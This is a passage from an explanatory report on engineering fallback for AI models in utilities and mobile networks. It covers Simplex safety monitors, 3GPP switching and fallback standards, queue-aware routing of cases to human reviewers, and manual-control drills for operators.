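The monitor needs only a pressure reading. It can work without detecting drift, identifying the cause of the rising pressure, or having ground truth or a baseline of past errors. It also makes a mistaken approval less dangerous. A bad version approved by the operations manager may waste electricity, but the monitor should replace it before the pipe bursts. Kumar's threshold rollback, by contrast, began only after performance had fallen.

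### What Simplex cannot cover

The protection depends on how well the recoverable states are calculated. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes formulas that engineers can work out in advance, which need little computing during operation but may be overcautious. If engineers could prove recovery only from pressures below 7 bar, the monitor would have to switch at 6.5 bar and might remove a good model every evening. The monitor could instead predict the plant's behaviour while it runs, but this requires more computing within the same short time.

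The calculation can become outdated, just as a model can. Suppose the utility installs a stronger pump that raises the pressure by 1 bar a second, and nobody updates the monitor. A reading just under 8.5 bar could rise to 9.5 bar by the next check and 11.5 bar by the time the simple controller stops the rise. Any change to the plant should therefore prompt a review of the monitor as well as the model.

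*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and the simple controller must also work in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the model, a crash can stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs the monitor and controller on a separate chip. A shared sensor is another weak point. If the pressure gauge reads 2 bar low, the monitor will switch too late, so an independent gauge would help.

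An earlier version of the same model is a poor substitute for the simple controller, because two models trained on similar data may fail in the same conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such shared faults as common in learned components, which is why Simplex pairs different kinds of controller instead of copies.

Switching controllers can itself do damage, as when a sudden change in pump speed sends a pressure surge through a pipe. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) addresses abrupt handovers by gradually changing each controller's share of control. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that designs that blend controllers are difficult to certify, so a smoother handover may mean losing the proof that justified using Simplex.

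Simplex also requires a measurable boundary between safe and unsafe states, so it would not catch a model that wastes energy for years without approaching that boundary. The pump-failure model has no such boundary, since no reading crosses a limit when the model stops flagging worn pumps. For models that only give advice, the operator still has to rely on alarms, tests and people.

### Switching and fallback in mobile networks

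Mobile networks have the most developed standards for switching between AI models and conventional methods, because their models run on millions of phones as well as in base stations. The models help aim radio beams, locate phones and predict the state of the radio channel.

3GPP issues its standards in numbered releases. Huang and colleagues report that it completed the core of Release 19's work on these uses in 2025, and that performance evaluation and phone tests continue through 2026. Release 20, on which work will continue through 2027, extends the standards to "two-sided" models, in which a phone compresses information that the base station then reconstructs. The first binding 6G standards are due in Release 21.

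The standards cover monitoring, activation, deactivation, switching between models, and fallback to a non-AI method. TS 28.105 also describes how an operator can compare a model's output with what happened on the network, set how often to do this, and suspend or cancel an update. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the work between a fast loop in the radio network, which would switch models or fall back temporarily, and a slower management loop, which would validate and retrain models.

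In mobile networks, authority over switching away from AI is not fully settled. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), a draft change for Release 19, covers the case where an active AI function on a phone no longer suits the conditions. The phone reports this but doesn't switch the function off itself, and the network should then deactivate it. According to Ericsson's *Solving standardization challenges in AI driven networks*, a phone is expected to monitor its own models and switch between them, while the base station manages whether the feature is active. A phone could therefore change models on its own but would have to wait for the network to turn off the AI feature.

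Under this arrangement, the time condition must also cover sending a message and receiving a reply. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) mentions "rapid fallback to legacy baselines", but Kumar found no time limit for switching or fallback in the Release 19 and 20 work items. Kumar argues that each device should be able to enter a non-AI mode on its own after a timeout or a detected failure, because the connection to the other side may be what has failed.

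Local fallback also limits the harm an attacker can do. If an attacker forges a command to fall back, the network loses only the benefit of the AI function, whereas a forged command to switch models could select a bad one. But an attacker who blocks a genuine command can keep a degraded model running, even if the command is encrypted or signed. A device that falls back after a timeout is protected against this because it doesn't need to receive the command.

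Two-sided models, which are split between two devices such as a phone and a base station, are harder to roll back. If the phone returns to its earlier version before the base station does, the base station will try to reconstruct a message from a model it wasn't paired with. Kumar proposes giving both sides a shared identifier and activation time, with a known recovery state if either side fails to confirm. Utilities could have the same problem if a vendor rolls back only one half of a system.

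### Sending the work to people

When no automatic fallback exists, an operator can send more of a model's cases to people until engineers repair the model. But a drifting model needs more checking while the number of checkers stays the same. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, analyse this problem with a queueing model, using content moderation as their example.

Each case has a risk score, s, between 0 and 1. If software handles the case, the expected cost of an error is 50s² when the software is stable and 100s² when it has drifted. A human review costs 2, and every case in the queue adds a cost of 0.5 per minute. The best policy sends a case to a person when

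expected cost of an error ≥ 2 + cost of making the queue longer

The last term matters a lot. Ten cases arrive each minute, but the five reviewers can handle only 1.2 each, or six in total. (The paper gives a capacity of 7.5, which doesn't match its own figures.) Using the paper's costs and distribution of risk scores, the table compares a policy that ignores the queue with one that assigns a cost of 6 to one more case in the queue.

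| Cost of a longer queue | Software | Send to a person if s is at least | Cases sent per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Stable | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| Ignored | Drifted | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 6 | Stable | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| 6 | Drifted | 0.28 | 4.6 |

If the policy ignores the queue, reviewers can't keep up even when the software is stable. The best policy therefore raises the threshold as the queue grows, which leaves more cases to the software. It lowers the threshold during drift if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion.

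Wang and Rachev used a simulation to compare this policy with a fixed threshold and with a policy that responded to the queue but not to drift.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The best policy had an average cost 55 percent lower than the fixed threshold, but only 3.5 percent lower than the policy that ignored drift. Nearly all the reduction therefore came from responding to the queue. Responding to drift cut severe errors by almost half, though, which would matter more in a waterworks than the average cost. The fixed threshold seems a weak comparison, since its nearly empty queue suggests it sent too few cases to people.

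The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the policy detects drift as soon as it begins. The earlier evidence on drift alarms and human review gives little reason to expect either. Simulated repairs take five minutes on average, although retraining takes days according to the paper.

The length of the repair matters because the paper's test for whether a team is large enough uses a long-run average. Suppose safety requires people to review eight cases a minute during drift and four at other times, and the software is in drift a fifth of the time. The average is 4.8 cases a minute, which is below the team's capacity of six. But the backlog grows by ten cases if each drift lasts five minutes and by about 40,000 if it lasts two weeks, even though the average is the same. An operator therefore has to plan for the longest repair it expects and decide in advance which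 work it will postpone.

### Manual skill and drills

Fallback to manual control also depends on people who still know how to do the job. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need when it fails, and note that keeping people involved in decisions helps to maintain their training. An operator who has accepted a model's pump settings for five years may have forgotten how the reservoirs behave under manual control, and newer staff may never have learned.

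Written procedures help, but staff have to practise them to find out whether they work. Once a month, a grid operator's staff could prepare the next day's load forecast without the model, then compare their forecast and the model's with the actual load. This takes little effort and carries no risk, because operations can continue to use the model's forecast. Staff who control pumps or valves should practise in a simulator first, then on the real plant during a quiet period with the automatic protection switched on.

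The frequency of drills should depend on how many people need practice. If a control room has 24 operators and two take part in each monthly drill, each operator practises once a year. Some drills should take place at night, when fewer experts are available, and some in winter, when the grid has less spare capacity. A drill announced weeks ahead tests the procedure but not how quickly people respond.

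The operator should time each stage of the drill and use the measured times in the time condition. If the plan allows an hour for the decision about a faulty forecast and the drill takes three, the total rises from 2.5 hours to 4.5. That is still within the six hours available, but another two-hour delay would exceed the limit. Drills also reveal ordinary obstacles, such as an expired password, a stored model that no longer runs on the current server, or a conventional forecast that nobody has adjusted for years.

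A few successful drills are weak evidence that fallback is reliable. Even if ten out of ten drills succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A single failure is more informative, because it usually reveals something that staff can fix. Until they fix it, the operator has good reason to postpone the next model update, since the operator may be unable to withdraw that update safely.
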